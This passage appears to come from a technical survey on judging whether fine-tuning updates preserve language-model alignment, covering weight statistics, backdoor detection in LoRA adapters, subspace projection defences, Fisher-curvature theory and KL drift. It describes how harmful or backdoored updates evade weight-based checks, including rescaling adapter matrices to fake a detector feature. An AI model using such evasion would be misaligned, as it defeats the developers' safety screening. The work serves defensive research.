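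In this experiment, the most tightly restricted update did the most harm. A plausible explanation is that a small adapter has too little capacity to learn the coding habit precisely, and can fit the data more easily by strengthening a general pattern of bad behaviour already latent in the model.

Each of the four figures comes from one training run, and the higher-rank adapters also learned their task more thoroughly, so rank may not be the only cause. In models with 7 and 14 billion weights, the rate stayed at or below about 2% at every rank in the same series. Results also varied between repeated runs. In one of five runs at rank 32, the adapter trained on insecure code misbehaved no more than its counterpart trained on secure code.

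Changing the data made much more difference than changing the rank. The next table shows the share of misaligned answers from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct after single training runs on three datasets.

| Type of update | Insecure code | Bad medical advice | Good medical advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank-32 adapter | 4.75% | 25.1% | 0.25% |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.12% | 22.1% | 1.0% |

The two medical adapters have the same rank, modify the same matrices and were trained for the same number of steps, but one is about a hundred times as likely as the other to produce a misaligned answer. A threshold on rank therefore cannot separate them. A harmful update also need not be low-rank. When Drake and Eberstadt kept only the strongest components of the fully fine-tuned bad-medical update, misbehaviour returned gradually as they added more components, so the harm was spread across many of them.

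Another experiment used full fine-tuning on insecure code with a penalty proportional to ‖θ − θ₀‖², the squared distance from the original weights, and repeated the run with stronger penalties. Misaligned answers stayed between 0.1% and 1.1%, while the strongest penalty stopped the model from learning to write insecure code at all. Full fine-tuning had therefore not avoided misalignment merely because its update was large. The result doesn't show whether limiting distance would prevent misalignment, because full fine-tuning on insecure code caused almost none even without the penalty. The same test on the bad medical advice would be more informative for an approval rule.

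### What the shape of an update says about its training

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared the weights of publicly released models before and after reinforcement learning. It counted a weight as unchanged if it moved by no more than 0.00001. By this measure, reinforcement learning left between 68.5% and 96% of the weights unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers, left only about 6% to 15% unchanged.

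Reinforcement learning changed few weights, but they were scattered across nearly every matrix, and the updates had more than 99% of the highest possible rank. The changes were therefore not confined to a few directions, and their sparsity doesn't show that they were gentler than denser updates.

The sparsity seems to come from the training data. When the data consisted of text that the model was already likely to produce, even supervised fine-tuning left up to 91% of the weights unchanged. Preference training on unfamiliar text, which Mukherjee and colleagues count as reinforcement learning, left only about 7% unchanged. The fraction of unchanged weights therefore suggests how familiar the training text was. Mukherjee and colleagues did not measure safety, and rewarding harmful answers that a model already gives occasionally would presumably also produce a sparse update.

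The count depends on the tolerance, too. In one experiment, two models trained in different ways matched on 94% of their weights at a tolerance of 0.00001 and on all of them at 0.0001. A rule based on this measure would have to fix the tolerance and the number format in advance.

LoRA changes weight matrices differently from full fine-tuning. In *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024) decomposed entire weight matrices before and after training, rather than the difference between them. The strongest components of the new matrix closely matched those of the old one after full fine-tuning, but after LoRA some strong components resembled nothing in the old matrix. The researchers call these "intruder dimensions", defined as singular vectors of the new matrix whose cosine similarity to every singular vector of the old matrix is below a chosen threshold.

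Intruder dimensions have a demonstrated link to behaviour, unlike the fraction of changed weights. In RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019, LoRA runs with more intruders forgot more of what the model had learned in its original training (a rank correlation of 0.97, where 1 means the two rankings match exactly). In LLaMA2-7B the correlation was 0.59. Intruders cause at least some of this forgetting. In one LLaMA2-7B model fine-tuned on mathematics, shrinking the top intruder in each matrix to 30% of its strength undid a third of the forgetting and lowered accuracy on the new task by only 0.1%.

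Shuttleworth and colleagues did not test for misalignment, though, which is different from forgetting. The intruder count is also misleading for comparing training methods. Full fine-tuning produced almost no intruders, yet it usually caused more forgetting than LoRA. An approver who preferred updates with fewer intruders would therefore tend to choose the models that had forgotten more.

Other statistics identify a model's origins. *Analysis on distribution and clustering of weight* (Ye, Tian and colleagues, 2025) measured the spread of the weights in each of seven types of matrix and grouped the matrices by their singular values. Both results were similar within the Llama, Qwen and SmolLM families but differed between them. The team then trained LoRA adapters for two small models on two datasets. The spread of the adapters' weights depended on the dataset and was nearly identical for different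 models trained on the same data. The grouping stayed the same as in the original model.

These fingerprints are promising, but the study covered only two models and two datasets and compared them by eye on graphs, which is weak evidence that the fingerprints can identify training data. The study also did not examine how any of the models behaved.

### Telling harmful adapters from harmless ones

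A few studies have directly tested whether weight statistics reveal a harmful adapter. *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance* describes an experiment with 38 rank-8 adapters for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. Some learned from good answers, and others from pairs of answers with the preferences reversed, so that training rewarded either the more harmful answer or the less helpful one.

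The norm rose steadily with the number of training steps, whatever the adapter was learning. In a pilot with six adapters, measures of shape, such as stable rank, distinguished the two kinds of reversed training, but measures of size did not. In the full experiment, a classifier that also used the directions of the strongest components separated every category without error, and most of the information came from the directions. This fits the claim in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) that alignment depends on a small, sharply curved part of weight space, where direction would matter more than distance.

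The classifier's scores had a rank correlation of 0.72 with how often the models fulfilled harmful requests, mostly because adapters with reversed preferences got high scores and those trained on good answers got low ones. Among adapters that had learned to prefer harmful answers, the norm alone ranked them almost perfectly by harmful compliance (0.99). This is expected, because more harmful training makes a model worse, but an approver who already knew the training was harmful would not need the norm.

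An earlier set of seven adapters shows that summary measures can miss a shift in behaviour. After 600 steps of harmful training, the norm and stable rank were within 4% of the average for healthy adapters, even though behaviour had diverged the most.

The classifier also failed on adapters built by a different method, which inserted a direction into the weights without training. It rated all of them as healthier than every adapter with reversed preferences. The inserted-direction adapters produced gibberish, so this failure may be weak evidence about working models, but an approver still could not rely on the classifier for a method it had not been trained on. The test sets also had only two to five adapters per category.

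Checks on weights are better suited to detecting backdoors. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, so a behavioural test will probably miss it unless the tester happens to use that trigger. In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on 400 clean and 100 backdoored adapters for each of three models with 2 to 3 billion weights. The detector used 20 statistics from a single layer. It made no mistakes on 50 new clean and 50 new backdoored adapters per model.

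Size contributed little to that result. The paper reports how often each statistic alone ranks a random backdoored adapter on the correct side of a random clean one (50% is chance). The norm and the largest singular value did so 57% to 65% of the time. Statistics that describe how concentrated the singular values are, or how extreme the individual entries are, did so 75% to 98% of the time.

By contrast, in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026), simple norm statistics separated backdoored from clean adapters perfectly. Both results could hold if norms mainly reflect how much and how intensely an adapter was trained. Norms would then reveal backdoors only when the backdoored adapters had been trained differently from the clean ones, and a threshold from one collection would be unlikely to work on another.

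Zero errors in 50 cases is consistent with a true error rate of up to about 6%. The backdoored test adapters used the same two types of trigger as the adapters used to train the detector, so the test did not include an attacker trying to evade it. Some statistics would be trivial to fake. One feature in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* is the ratio between the norms of an adapter's two matrices, B and A. An attacker can set that ratio to any value by multiplying B by a constant and dividing A by the same constant, which leaves BA, and therefore the model's behaviour, unchanged.

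### Checking an update against its description

Size and shape are more useful for checking whether an update is what its developer says it is. If the developer declares a merged rank-8 adapter, the difference in each adapted matrix should have at most eight sizeable singular values, with only rounding noise after them, and the other matrices should be unchanged. If the developer declares a compressed copy made by rounding each weight to the nearest permitted value, no weight should have moved by more than half the gap between neighbouring values. A larger movement means something besides rounding took place. There may be a legitimate reason, since some compression methods adjust weights to offset rounding errors, but the developer should be able to explain it.

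Other mismatches are weaker evidence. A norm typical of 2,000 training steps is odd in an adapter whose record lists 50, though a higher learning rate could explain it. An update described as light reinforcement learning on the model's own answers would look suspicious if it had changed 90% of the weights.

An approver can reasonably send an update that doesn't match its description to a full behavioural test. A match doesn't justify skipping the test, because the description may also fit harmful updates. Kadadekar found large falls in refusals among ordinary compressed copies of models, and "rank-32 adapter trained on medical advice" accurately describes both of Drake and Eberstadt's medical adapters.

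## Does an update stay safe if it avoids the weights that safety depends on?

An update's size is a poor guide to its safety, but its direction may be a better one. If a model's refusals depend on a small part of its weights, an update that doesn't change that part should not change the refusals either. An approver could check the weight files to confirm that the update left that part unchanged.

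In 2024 Boyi Wei and colleagues found support for this idea through pruning, which means setting chosen weights to zero. They scored each weight by how much it contributed to refusing harmful requests. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* reports that removing a particular 3% of the weights made safety collapse, while removing a random 3% had a negligible effect.

Wei and colleagues also froze those weights so that later fine-tuning could not change them, but found that this was not enough to preserve alignment, as Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) note in *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*.

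It is also hard to say which weights belong on the list. In *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*, Li, Su and colleagues (2026) repeated the search with ten different sets of safety examples, then divided the number of weights found every time by the number found at least once. With Wei and colleagues' scores, this ratio was between 0.28 and 0.72 for open chat models with 7 to 13 billion weights. It fell to between 0.15 and 0.37 after they excluded weights that also mattered for ordinary questions. Ten unrelated lists would have almost no weights in common, so these lists do seem to share a core. But a developer who froze the weights on one list would leave many of the weights on another unprotected.

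### Removing the risky part of an update

Later defences work with directions instead of single weights. A direction in weight space is a pattern of changes to many weights at once, and a subspace contains every combination of a few chosen directions. Projecting an update onto a subspace keeps the part that lies inside the subspace and discards the rest.

Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024) introduced a well-known defence of this kind in *Safe LoRA*. After someone has trained a LoRA adapter, the method treats each layer as follows:

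1. Subtract the weights of an unaligned model from those of the aligned one: V = W_aligned − W_unaligned. Developers of open models often publish both, as a "base" and a "chat" version.
2. Build the projection matrix Ĉ = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ. Multiplying an update by Ĉ keeps only the output patterns that occur in V.
3. Calculate the cosine similarity between the adapter's change, ΔW, and the projected change, ĈΔW.
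4. If the similarity is below a threshold τ, replace ΔW with ĈΔW. Otherwise leave the layer alone.

For example, take the small matrix from the previous section, whose ΔW has rows (0.03, 0) and (0.04, 0.05). Suppose that alignment training changed only the layer's first output, so V has zeros in its second row and step 2 needs a generalised inverse. The projection keeps the first row of ΔW and sets the second to zero. The similarity between the original and projected ΔW is 0.42, so the method would install the projected version if the threshold were 0.5 and change nothing if it were 0.3.

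The example works because V has low rank. If V is square and has full rank, every output pattern occurs in it, so the exact projection is the identity and leaves the update unchanged. Hsu and colleagues also propose a faster formula, C = VVᵀ/‖V‖_F, which is not a true projection because it multiplies the part of the update along each output pattern in V by σ²/‖V‖_F, where σ is that pattern's singular value. If V had singular values of 0.3 and 0.1, the formula would keep 28% of the update along the stronger pattern and 3% along the weaker one. Some of the protection could therefore come from shrinking the update.

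The faster formula led to safer answers than the exact one when Hsu and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples. GPT-4 rated the answers from 1 (safest) to 5, and the average was 1.06 with the faster formula and 1.18 with the exact one. Projecting about 11% of the layers was enough for this model, but Llama-3-8B-Instruct needed up to 35%.

Null-space methods start from the model's activations. *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models* (2026 paper) requires that

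ΔW·X = 0,

where each column of X is a layer's input on a harmful prompt. It follows that (W + ΔW)X = WX, so the layer responds to those prompts exactly as before. With many varied prompts, only an update of zero might satisfy the equation. The method therefore finds the input directions that harmful prompts hardly use and restricts each weight update to those directions.

In the small example, suppose harmful prompts activate only the layer's first input. The null-space method would then delete the first column of ΔW and keep only the entry 0.05, whereas Safe LoRA kept only the entry 0.03. Two defences with the same purpose can keep entirely different parts of the same update because Safe LoRA keeps changes that resemble alignment training, while the null-space method keeps changes that don't affect harmful prompts.

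*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* describes two more methods. SaLoRA is meant to preserve the activations that safety prompts produce, and AsFT keeps each training step in line with the direction of alignment training.

All of these methods modify an update, but an approver needs to decide whether to accept it. *Safe Pruning LoRA* (2025) comes closer to this. It measures the distance between a finished adapter and its projection, and treats a small distance as a sign that alignment has been preserved. This check is unreliable if the subspace used for the projection represents alignment poorly.

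### Why equal steps can have unequal effects

*The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, by Max Springer, Chung Peng Lee and colleagues, gives the idea a mathematical form. They score alignment by the average log-probability that a model assigns to ideal answers y on a set of alignment prompts x:

u(θ) = average of log p_θ(y|x).

The alignment loss is the old model's score minus the new model's. If the old model's probabilities match the ideal answers exactly, this loss is the average of log p₀(y|x) − log p₁(y|x) over answers drawn from the old model, which is the KL divergence between the two models on those prompts.

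For a small update, one can expand this divergence in powers of Δθ. The constant term is zero because a model does not diverge from itself. The linear term is also zero, because the divergence is never negative and so has its minimum at Δθ = 0. The first term that remains is quadratic:

alignment loss ≈ ½ ΔθᵀFΔθ.

F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how much a small weight change in each direction alters the model's output probabilities. It is the average of ggᵀ over prompts x and the model's own answers y, where g is the gradient of log p_θ(y|x), or how fast the log-probability changes with each weight. F has a row and a column for every weight, so it is too large to compute in full, and researchers approximate it one weight matrix at a time.

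The eigenvectors of F are directions in weight space, and its eigenvalues are the curvatures along them. Suppose one direction has a curvature of 100 and another 0.01. A step of length 0.1 in the first direction does ½ × 100 × 0.1² = 0.5 units of damage. A step of the same length in the second does ½ × 0.01 × 0.1² = 0.00005, or 10,000 times less. Even if only 1% of an update's length is in the first direction, that part does as much damage as the part in the second.

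The formula is a local approximation and can be wrong, unlike the provable bounds that Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues look for. Suppose a model has one weight, w, which sets the probability that a reply begins with "Sorry" to p = 1/(1 + e⁻ʷ). Then F = p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 50%. Raising p to 80% increases w by 1.39, and the formula gives a loss of 0.24, close to the exact KL divergence of 0.22.

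Now suppose the model begins with "Sorry" 99% of the time, so F is only about 0.01. If an update lowers that to 50%, the formula gives a divergence of 0.10, but the exact value is 0.64. A model that refuses confidently appears insensitive before the update, so its Fisher matrix can badly underestimate the damage from a large update.

Like the KL divergence itself, the formula also counts improvements as damage, because the derivation assumes that the old model was already ideal.

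Training on harmless data often weakens a model's refusals, so real updates must be far from random. A random update would pose little risk, because in a model with a billion weights and 1,000 directions that safety depends on, only about a millionth of the update's squared length would lie in those directions.

### How training can turn towards sensitive directions

Springer and colleagues suggest that training can begin by avoiding the sensitive directions and then turn towards them. They prove results for models that meet three requirements, which they call the Alignment Instability Condition:

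- **Low-rank sensitivity.** Along each of d directions, the curvature of the alignment loss is at least λ. The curvatures in all other directions add up to no more than a small number ε.
- **Initial orthogonality.** At the start of fine-tuning, the gradient of the fine-tuning loss has a length of at most ε inside the sensitive subspace.
- **Curvature coupling.** As training moves the weights, the gradient turns towards the sensitive subspace at a rate of at least γ.

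Training moves the weights against the gradient g of the fine-tuning loss. After a short time t, the total movement is

θ(t) − θ₀ = −t·g + (t²/2)·Hg + smaller terms,

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of that loss. The term −t·g almost entirely avoids the sensitive subspace, because of initial orthogonality. The term with t² need not avoid it.

Two weights are enough to show the effect. Let h be a harmless weight with curvature 0.01 and s a sensitive one with curvature 100, and let the fine-tuning loss be −h − hs. Both weights start at zero, where changing s has no effect on the fine-tuning loss, so training at first increases only h. Once h is above zero, increasing s also lowers the loss, so training begins to increase s. After a short time t, h is about t and s is about t²/2.

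At t = 0.1, the drift s is 0.005 and the alignment loss is ½ × 100 × 0.005² = 0.00125. At t = 0.2, s is 0.02 and the loss is 0.02. Doubling the training time multiplies the loss by sixteen. This is the paper's fourth-power law, which holds because the drift grows with the square of time and the loss grows with the square of the drift.

The paper defines γ in two ways. Informally, γ measures only how fast training turns towards the sensitive subspace, and the loss grows in proportion to λγ²t⁴. The formal definition is γ ≤ ‖F^½·P·Hg‖, where P projects onto the sensitive subspace, so γ already includes the curvature of the alignment loss through F. In the example, γ is 1 by the informal definition and 10 by the formal one. The formal statement of the law multiplies by λ again, which would make the loss in the example 100 times too large. The proof in the appendix gives γ²t⁴, without the extra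 factor.

A more serious problem with the proof is that its lower bound on the loss subtracts an error term that may grow as t³. At small t, t³ is larger than t⁴ (0.001 versus 0.0001 at t = 0.1), so the bound can be negative and guarantee nothing. The law would need tighter control of that error to hold in general.

Springer and colleagues call the degradation "structurally inevitable", but that holds only under their assumptions. The fine-tuning loss must be smooth, training must proceed in infinitely small steps, and the model must meet all three parts of the condition. The old model must also be perfectly aligned, although an appendix replaces this with a weaker assumption about how the loss behaves nearby. They found the expected low-rank structure in real models. They did not measure curvature coupling, which they say would take too much computation, or track how alignment loss grew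 during training. The mechanism is plausible, but this work does not show how often it causes the damage that developers see.

### Checking the start of training or the finished weights

The argument does undermine one possible rule, which is to approve a whole training run if its first gradient avoids the sensitive subspace. In the two-weight example, a developer using this rule would approve a run that later damages alignment.

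An experiment in *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) supports this worry. The researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct extra safety training until it fulfilled none of the harmful requests in a benchmark. They then fully fine-tuned it on 100 harmless examples from Alpaca, a set of general instructions. When the examples were chosen at random, the fine-tuned model fulfilled 63.4% of the harmful requests. Choosing examples whose gradients least resembled those of harmful training only reduced this to 54.5%, and a second way of selecting low-conflict examples raised it to 70.6%.

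The finished weight difference Δθ, by contrast, includes any change of direction during training. At t = 0.2 in the two-weight example, Δθ is (0.2, 0.02), and ½ΔθᵀFΔθ is about 0.02, nearly all of it from the sensitive weight. An approver who had the weight files from before and after the update would see the damage by measuring this difference.

Unlike checking only the first gradient, removing the sensitive part of every training step keeps the total change outside the original sensitive subspace, regardless of the loss's curvature. The update could still affect safety if the sensitive directions change as the weights move.

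Guo and colleagues found a large change of this kind. They calculated separate Fisher matrices for refusing harmful requests and for answering science questions. Extra safety training had reduced the largest curvature for refusals roughly a hundredfold in most layers. Fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples then raised it by a factor of 11.2 in part of the last layer, compared with 1.2 for science questions. In the one-weight model, curvature is low when the model refuses with confidence and rises as that confidence falls, which may partly explain these changes. Whatever the cause, a Fisher matrix calculated before an update can be out of date by the end of it.

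Springer and colleagues tested their Overlap Score, a check on finished weights. They used a random projection to compress each matrix's gradients on 100 safe answers to 4,096 numbers, then estimated F from the compressed gradients. They compressed the finished weight change ΔW in the same way to get a vector z. The score is zᵀFz, which equals the estimated alignment loss apart from a factor of two.

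They fine-tuned two small models, Qwen3-1.7B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on seven datasets. A language model then scored the fine-tuned models' answers to 520 harmful requests from the AdvBench benchmark on a scale of 1 to 5, where 5 is the most harmful.

| Training data | Qwen, full | Qwen, LoRA | Llama, full | Llama, LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 1.11 |
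| Dialogue summaries | 2.15 | 2.07 | 1.77 | 1.10 |
| 100 random Alpaca examples | 2.92 | 2.68 | 1.76 | 1.31 |
| 100 random school maths problems | 3.42 | 3.63 | 1.38 | 1.10 |
| 100 Alpaca examples selected to weaken safety | 3.68 | 3.15 | 3.70 | 1.18 |
| Risky financial advice | 3.78 | 3.94 | 3.82 | 4.71 |
| Bad medical advice | 3.86 | 3.92 | 3.65 | 2.46 |
| Openly harmful answers | 3.98 | 4.55 | 4.51 | 4.89 |

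Under full fine-tuning, the Overlap Scores for bad medical and risky financial advice were similar to the score for openly harmful answers. The summaries, random Alpaca examples and maths problems scored much lower. The score distinguished updates by their relation to safety, which makes this a better result than any threshold on size or rank could offer.

The selected Alpaca examples were the main exception. They made Llama about as harmful as the bad advice did, but their Overlap Score was not clearly different from those of the harmless datasets. The maths problems are a second difficulty, which the paper does not discuss. They raised Qwen's harmfulness to 3.42, not far below the bad medical advice, yet the paper places them in the low-scoring group. A threshold between the groups could have wrongly approved updates trained on either dataset. The paper compares the scores on graphs and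 gives no threshold, error rates or correlation coefficient.

With LoRA, the Overlap Score had no clear relation to harmfulness. Springer and colleagues suggest that the intruder dimensions that Shuttleworth and colleagues found may be the cause, because these dimensions change the directions that the original Fisher matrix describes. This is a serious limitation for an approver, since many people fine-tune models with LoRA.

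Springer and colleagues present the score as a way to predict risk before anyone sees a safety failure. Developers could use it to screen a trained model before release, but they need the finished ΔW to calculate it, so they cannot use it to identify dangerous datasets before training.

LoRA alone does not keep an update away from sensitive directions for long. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, the safety-trained Llama model fulfilled 11.0% of harmful requests after LoRA fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples and 31.2% after LoRA fine-tuning on 5,000. Full fine-tuning gave 59.6% and 67.6%, averaged over two runs.

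An approver also cannot judge a model's fragility from how concentrated its safety directions are. *When Skills Meet Safety* (2026) compared safety-related weight changes in five models and found that the strongest component was between 69 and 96 times as strong as the next. Phi-4, which had the highest ratio, resisted attackers who adapted their jailbreaks to the model, but two Qwen models with ratios of about 69 and 90 did not.

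### Whether any directions belong to safety alone

Projection defences rely on separating the harmful part of an update from the useful part. Ponkshe and colleagues tested whether this is possible in five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion weights.

They built their candidate "safety subspaces" much as Safe LoRA does. They subtracted a base model's weights from those of its aligned version and kept the k strongest directions of the difference. They repeated the work with models they trained only on safe answers, in case ordinary alignment training was too broad. They then made a useful update by training on 20,000 maths problems and a harmful one by training on 4,000 unsafe answers.

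Neither the useful nor the harmful updates favoured the supposed safety subspace. The share of an update's squared length inside the subspace rose steadily with the subspace's size, k, at about the same rate for both kinds of update. The share rose at about the same rate in randomly chosen subspaces.

The updates had a larger effect when projected onto the subspace than onto a random subspace of the same size. With a quarter of the possible directions kept, the useful update raised the maths accuracy of the 1.5-billion-weight Qwen2.5 model from 47% to 53%, compared with 50% for the random subspace. The harmful update raised the model's harm score from 1.55 to 1.80 on a five-point scale, compared with 1.65 for the random subspace. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that any training in these directions has a large effect, whether good or bad.

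The results for Llama-2-7B fit that conclusion less well. With half of the directions, the harm score rose from 1.74 to 2.61 for the supposed safety subspace and to 2.15 for the random one, while maths accuracy was almost the same, at 26% and 25%. In this model, the supposed safety directions seem to account for a larger share of the harm than of the benefit, so a partly separate safety subspace remains possible.

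A more realistic test used contaminated data, in which 20% of the examples were harmful and the rest were maths problems. This time the researchers projected the update away from the safety subspace, hoping to remove the harm and keep the maths. The table gives maths accuracy and harm score for three of the models, with about half of the directions kept.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Full update | Safety subspace removed | Random subspace removed |
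|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 61%, 1.47 | 73%, 1.99 | 65%, 1.69 | 64%, 1.57 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74%, 1.30 | 81%, 1.96 | 75%, 1.60 | 75%, 1.48 |
| Llama-2-7B | 20%, 1.74 | 30%, 3.08 | 25%, 2.15 | 25%, 2.15 |

Harmfulness fell, but most or much of the gain in maths was lost too. Removing the supposed safety subspace was no better than removing a random one, and in the two Qwen models it reduced harm less. The researchers also gave the two Qwen models a general knowledge test and saw no decline, so a broad loss of ability does not explain the lower harm scores.

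They then looked for a safety subspace elsewhere by comparing the strongest directions of each update. If safety had its own directions, alignment training and harmful training should both use them, since one strengthens safety and the other weakens it. But the strongest overlap was never between those two in any layer of any model. Harmful updates overlapped more with useful updates than with alignment updates.

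These results are direct evidence against defences that take their subspace from the difference between an aligned model and its base. They show that projection prevents some harm but reduces useful learning by about as much, and an approver could get the same trade-off by accepting a smaller update.

### Protecting safety in different coordinates

Kim, Won and colleagues (2026) respond to this evidence in *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*. They accept that safety and useful skills are mixed in the model's ordinary weights, but argue that a change of coordinates can partly separate them.

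WSR-Tune records a layer's inputs on harmful prompts paired with safe refusals and finds the main directions among those inputs. These directions form a matrix U, which is used to rewrite the weights W as W̃ = WU. The method then freezes the entries of W̃ that most influence the refusals and trains the rest. Each entry of W̃ is a combination of ordinary weights, so most individual weights can still change as long as the protected combinations stay fixed.

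After ordinary fine-tuning of Llama-2-7B-Chat on school maths, attacks succeeded 20.8% of the time, averaged over direct requests and three jailbreak methods. Freezing important weights in the original coordinates reduced this to 9.2%, and WSR-Tune, which freezes them in new coordinates, reduced it to 6.9%. Maths accuracy was 41.2%, 40.4% and 39.0% respectively. Most of the reduction in successful attacks therefore came from freezing important weights, while changing the coordinates reduced them a little further and lowered accuracy slightly.

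The choice of coordinates mattered more in another experiment, on a version of Llama-2-7B that the researchers had safety-tuned. Attacks succeeded 34.0% of the time when they froze 10% of the original weights, and 14.7% of the time when they froze 10% in the new coordinates.

Kim and colleagues also measured how selective the protection was. The protected directions carried 53% of the activation strength on new safety examples and 36% on maths problems. In the original coordinates, the figures were 32% and 29%. The protection is more selective in the new coordinates, but it still restricts a good deal of what the model uses for maths, and Kim and colleagues do not claim complete separation.

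The paper's tests of other defences also show a trade-off. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with LoRA, Safe LoRA lowered attack success from 5.8% to 3.9% but also lowered maths accuracy from 25.3% to 22.0%. SaLoRA did worse than no defence on both measures, with 6.6% attack success and 23.2% maths accuracy. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, AsFT cut attack success to 5.3%, but maths accuracy was 19.7%, less than half that of ordinary full fine-tuning.

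*Interpretable Safety Alignment via SAE-Constructed Low-Rank Subspace Adaptation* (2025) gives a theoretical argument for changing coordinates with a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses activations as a large number of features, few of which are active at once. The paper proves that a search using these features can recover the safety subspace with arbitrarily small error, while the error of a search in the original activations never shrinks to zero. The proof assumes something close to the point in dispute, which is that activations are mixtures of separate meaningful features, some of which concern safety.

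### Two meanings of "safety subspace"

The papers on the two sides define a safety subspace in different ways. Hsu et al. and Ponkshe et al. derive it from the weight change that turned a base model into an aligned one. That training also teaches a model to follow instructions and hold a conversation, so the resulting directions probably don't concern only safety. Springer et al. instead use the directions in which small weight changes most alter safe answers, and Kim et al. use the activations that safety examples produce.

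Ponkshe and colleagues looked for a subspace that affects only safety, whereas Springer and colleagues' argument requires only that movement along certain directions damages safety, even if those directions also matter for maths. Both could be right, because a model's refusals may depend on a few sensitive directions in which useful training also needs to move the weights. Heavy overlap with those directions would then be a good reason to test an update, but rejecting every such update would also rule out many useful ones.

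Ponkshe and colleagues did not test subspaces taken from a Fisher matrix. Repeating their contaminated-data experiment with such a subspace would show whether removing the sensitive directions reduces harm faster than it reduces useful learning.

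## Does small drift in a model's outputs mean its alignment is retained?

An approver who compares two models' outputs instead of their weights doesn't need to know which weights safety depends on. Researchers have mainly tested whether KL divergence, the usual measure of output drift, predicts lost skills, and much less often whether it predicts that a model will stop refusing harmful requests.

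### How to calculate the drift

As before, KL(p₀ ‖ p₁) is the sum of p₀ · log(p₀ / p₁) over the possible next tokens. Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, and a user has just asked for help with a crime.

| Next word | Old model, p₀ | New model, p₁ | p₀ · log(p₀ / p₁) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorry | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.365 |
| Unfortunately | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0 |
| Sure | 0.01 | 0.31 | −0.034 |

The terms add up to 0.33 nats (the unit when the logarithm is natural). Putting the new model first gives 0.82, because the first model's probabilities weight the terms in the sum. The old model almost never began with "Sure", so that word adds little when the old model is first, and the total comes from the drop in the probability of "Sorry". When the new model is first, its 31% chance of beginning with "Sure" contributes most of the total. The usual order, with the old model first, is therefore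 most sensitive to things the old model did and the new one has stopped doing. An approver who worries about new behaviour has reason to calculate both.

For longer texts, the checker feeds both models the same text and averages the KL divergence over all positions. Vocabularies can exceed 150,000 tokens, but Felicio's *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) kept only the old model's 64 most likely tokens at each position, grouped the rest together, and lost a median of 0.3% of the divergence. A method that needs less compute samples replies from the first model and compares the models' probabilities only for the sampled tokens. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues, 2026) averages r − log r − 1 over those tokens, where r is the second model's probability for the token divided by the first's. The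 average approaches the KL divergence as more tokens are sampled, and no token can contribute a negative amount.

Rounding errors can distort the measured drift between two nearly identical models, which is when an approver most wants to rely on it. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) compared a small Qwen model with compressed copies of itself and found that the standard KL divergence function in PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, was least reliable for the copies closest to the original.

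On the prompts the checker chose, a small KL divergence limits how much the model's behaviour can change. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any kind of reply, including a harmful one, can change by at most √(KL/2), where KL covers the whole reply. A divergence of 0.0002 nats limits the change to one percentage point. But a reply's divergence is the sum over its tokens. At 0.01 nats per token, a 200-token reply has a divergence of 2 nats and the bound reaches 100 percentage points, so the inequality no longer limits the change. Useful fine-tunes usually drift too far for the inequality to help, so the case for the check has to rest on experiments.

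The guarantee also says nothing about other prompts. If the checker uses only maths questions, the crime example above never enters the average.

### Drift as a predictor of forgetting

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) ran the best-known experiments for *RL's Razor*, to find out why reinforcement learning erases fewer old skills than supervised fine-tuning. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on maths, science questions and the use of software tools, and trained a 7-billion-parameter robot controller to pick up a can. For each task they produced dozens of versions with different settings. They measured forgetting in the language models as the fall in scores on unrelated benchmarks of common sense, general knowledge, truthfulness, instruction following and programming. At the same score on the new task, the versions trained by reinforcement learning had kept nearly all their old performance,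 while the supervised ones had lost a good deal, most of all when trained on maths.

KL(old ‖ new) on prompts from the new task predicted the loss of old skills under either training method. An approver could use it to estimate that loss without testing the old skills or even listing them.

Shenfeld and colleagues studied the relation between KL divergence and forgetting more closely in a very small network, because reinforcement learning on language models takes a lot of computation. The network first learned to recognise clothing and to classify handwritten digits as even or odd, then trained further on digits alone. The team measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on clothing. Any even digit counted as a correct answer to an image of an even digit, so the network could solve the task in many different ways. A quadratic curve in the KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting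 (R² = 0.96), compared with 71% for the language models. The researchers attribute the looser fit to noise in their estimates.

The researchers then controlled the drift directly. For each digit image, they calculated "oracle" labels, which are as close to the old network's answers as correct labels can be. If the old network gave each even digit a probability of 18% and each odd digit 2%, the oracle labels for an even image would give each even digit 20%. One of the ordinary supervised runs instead taught the network to answer "0" for every even image. Supervised training on the oracle labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did, so the training method itself was not what protected the old skill. This is better evidence than the correlation, although it comes only from the small network.

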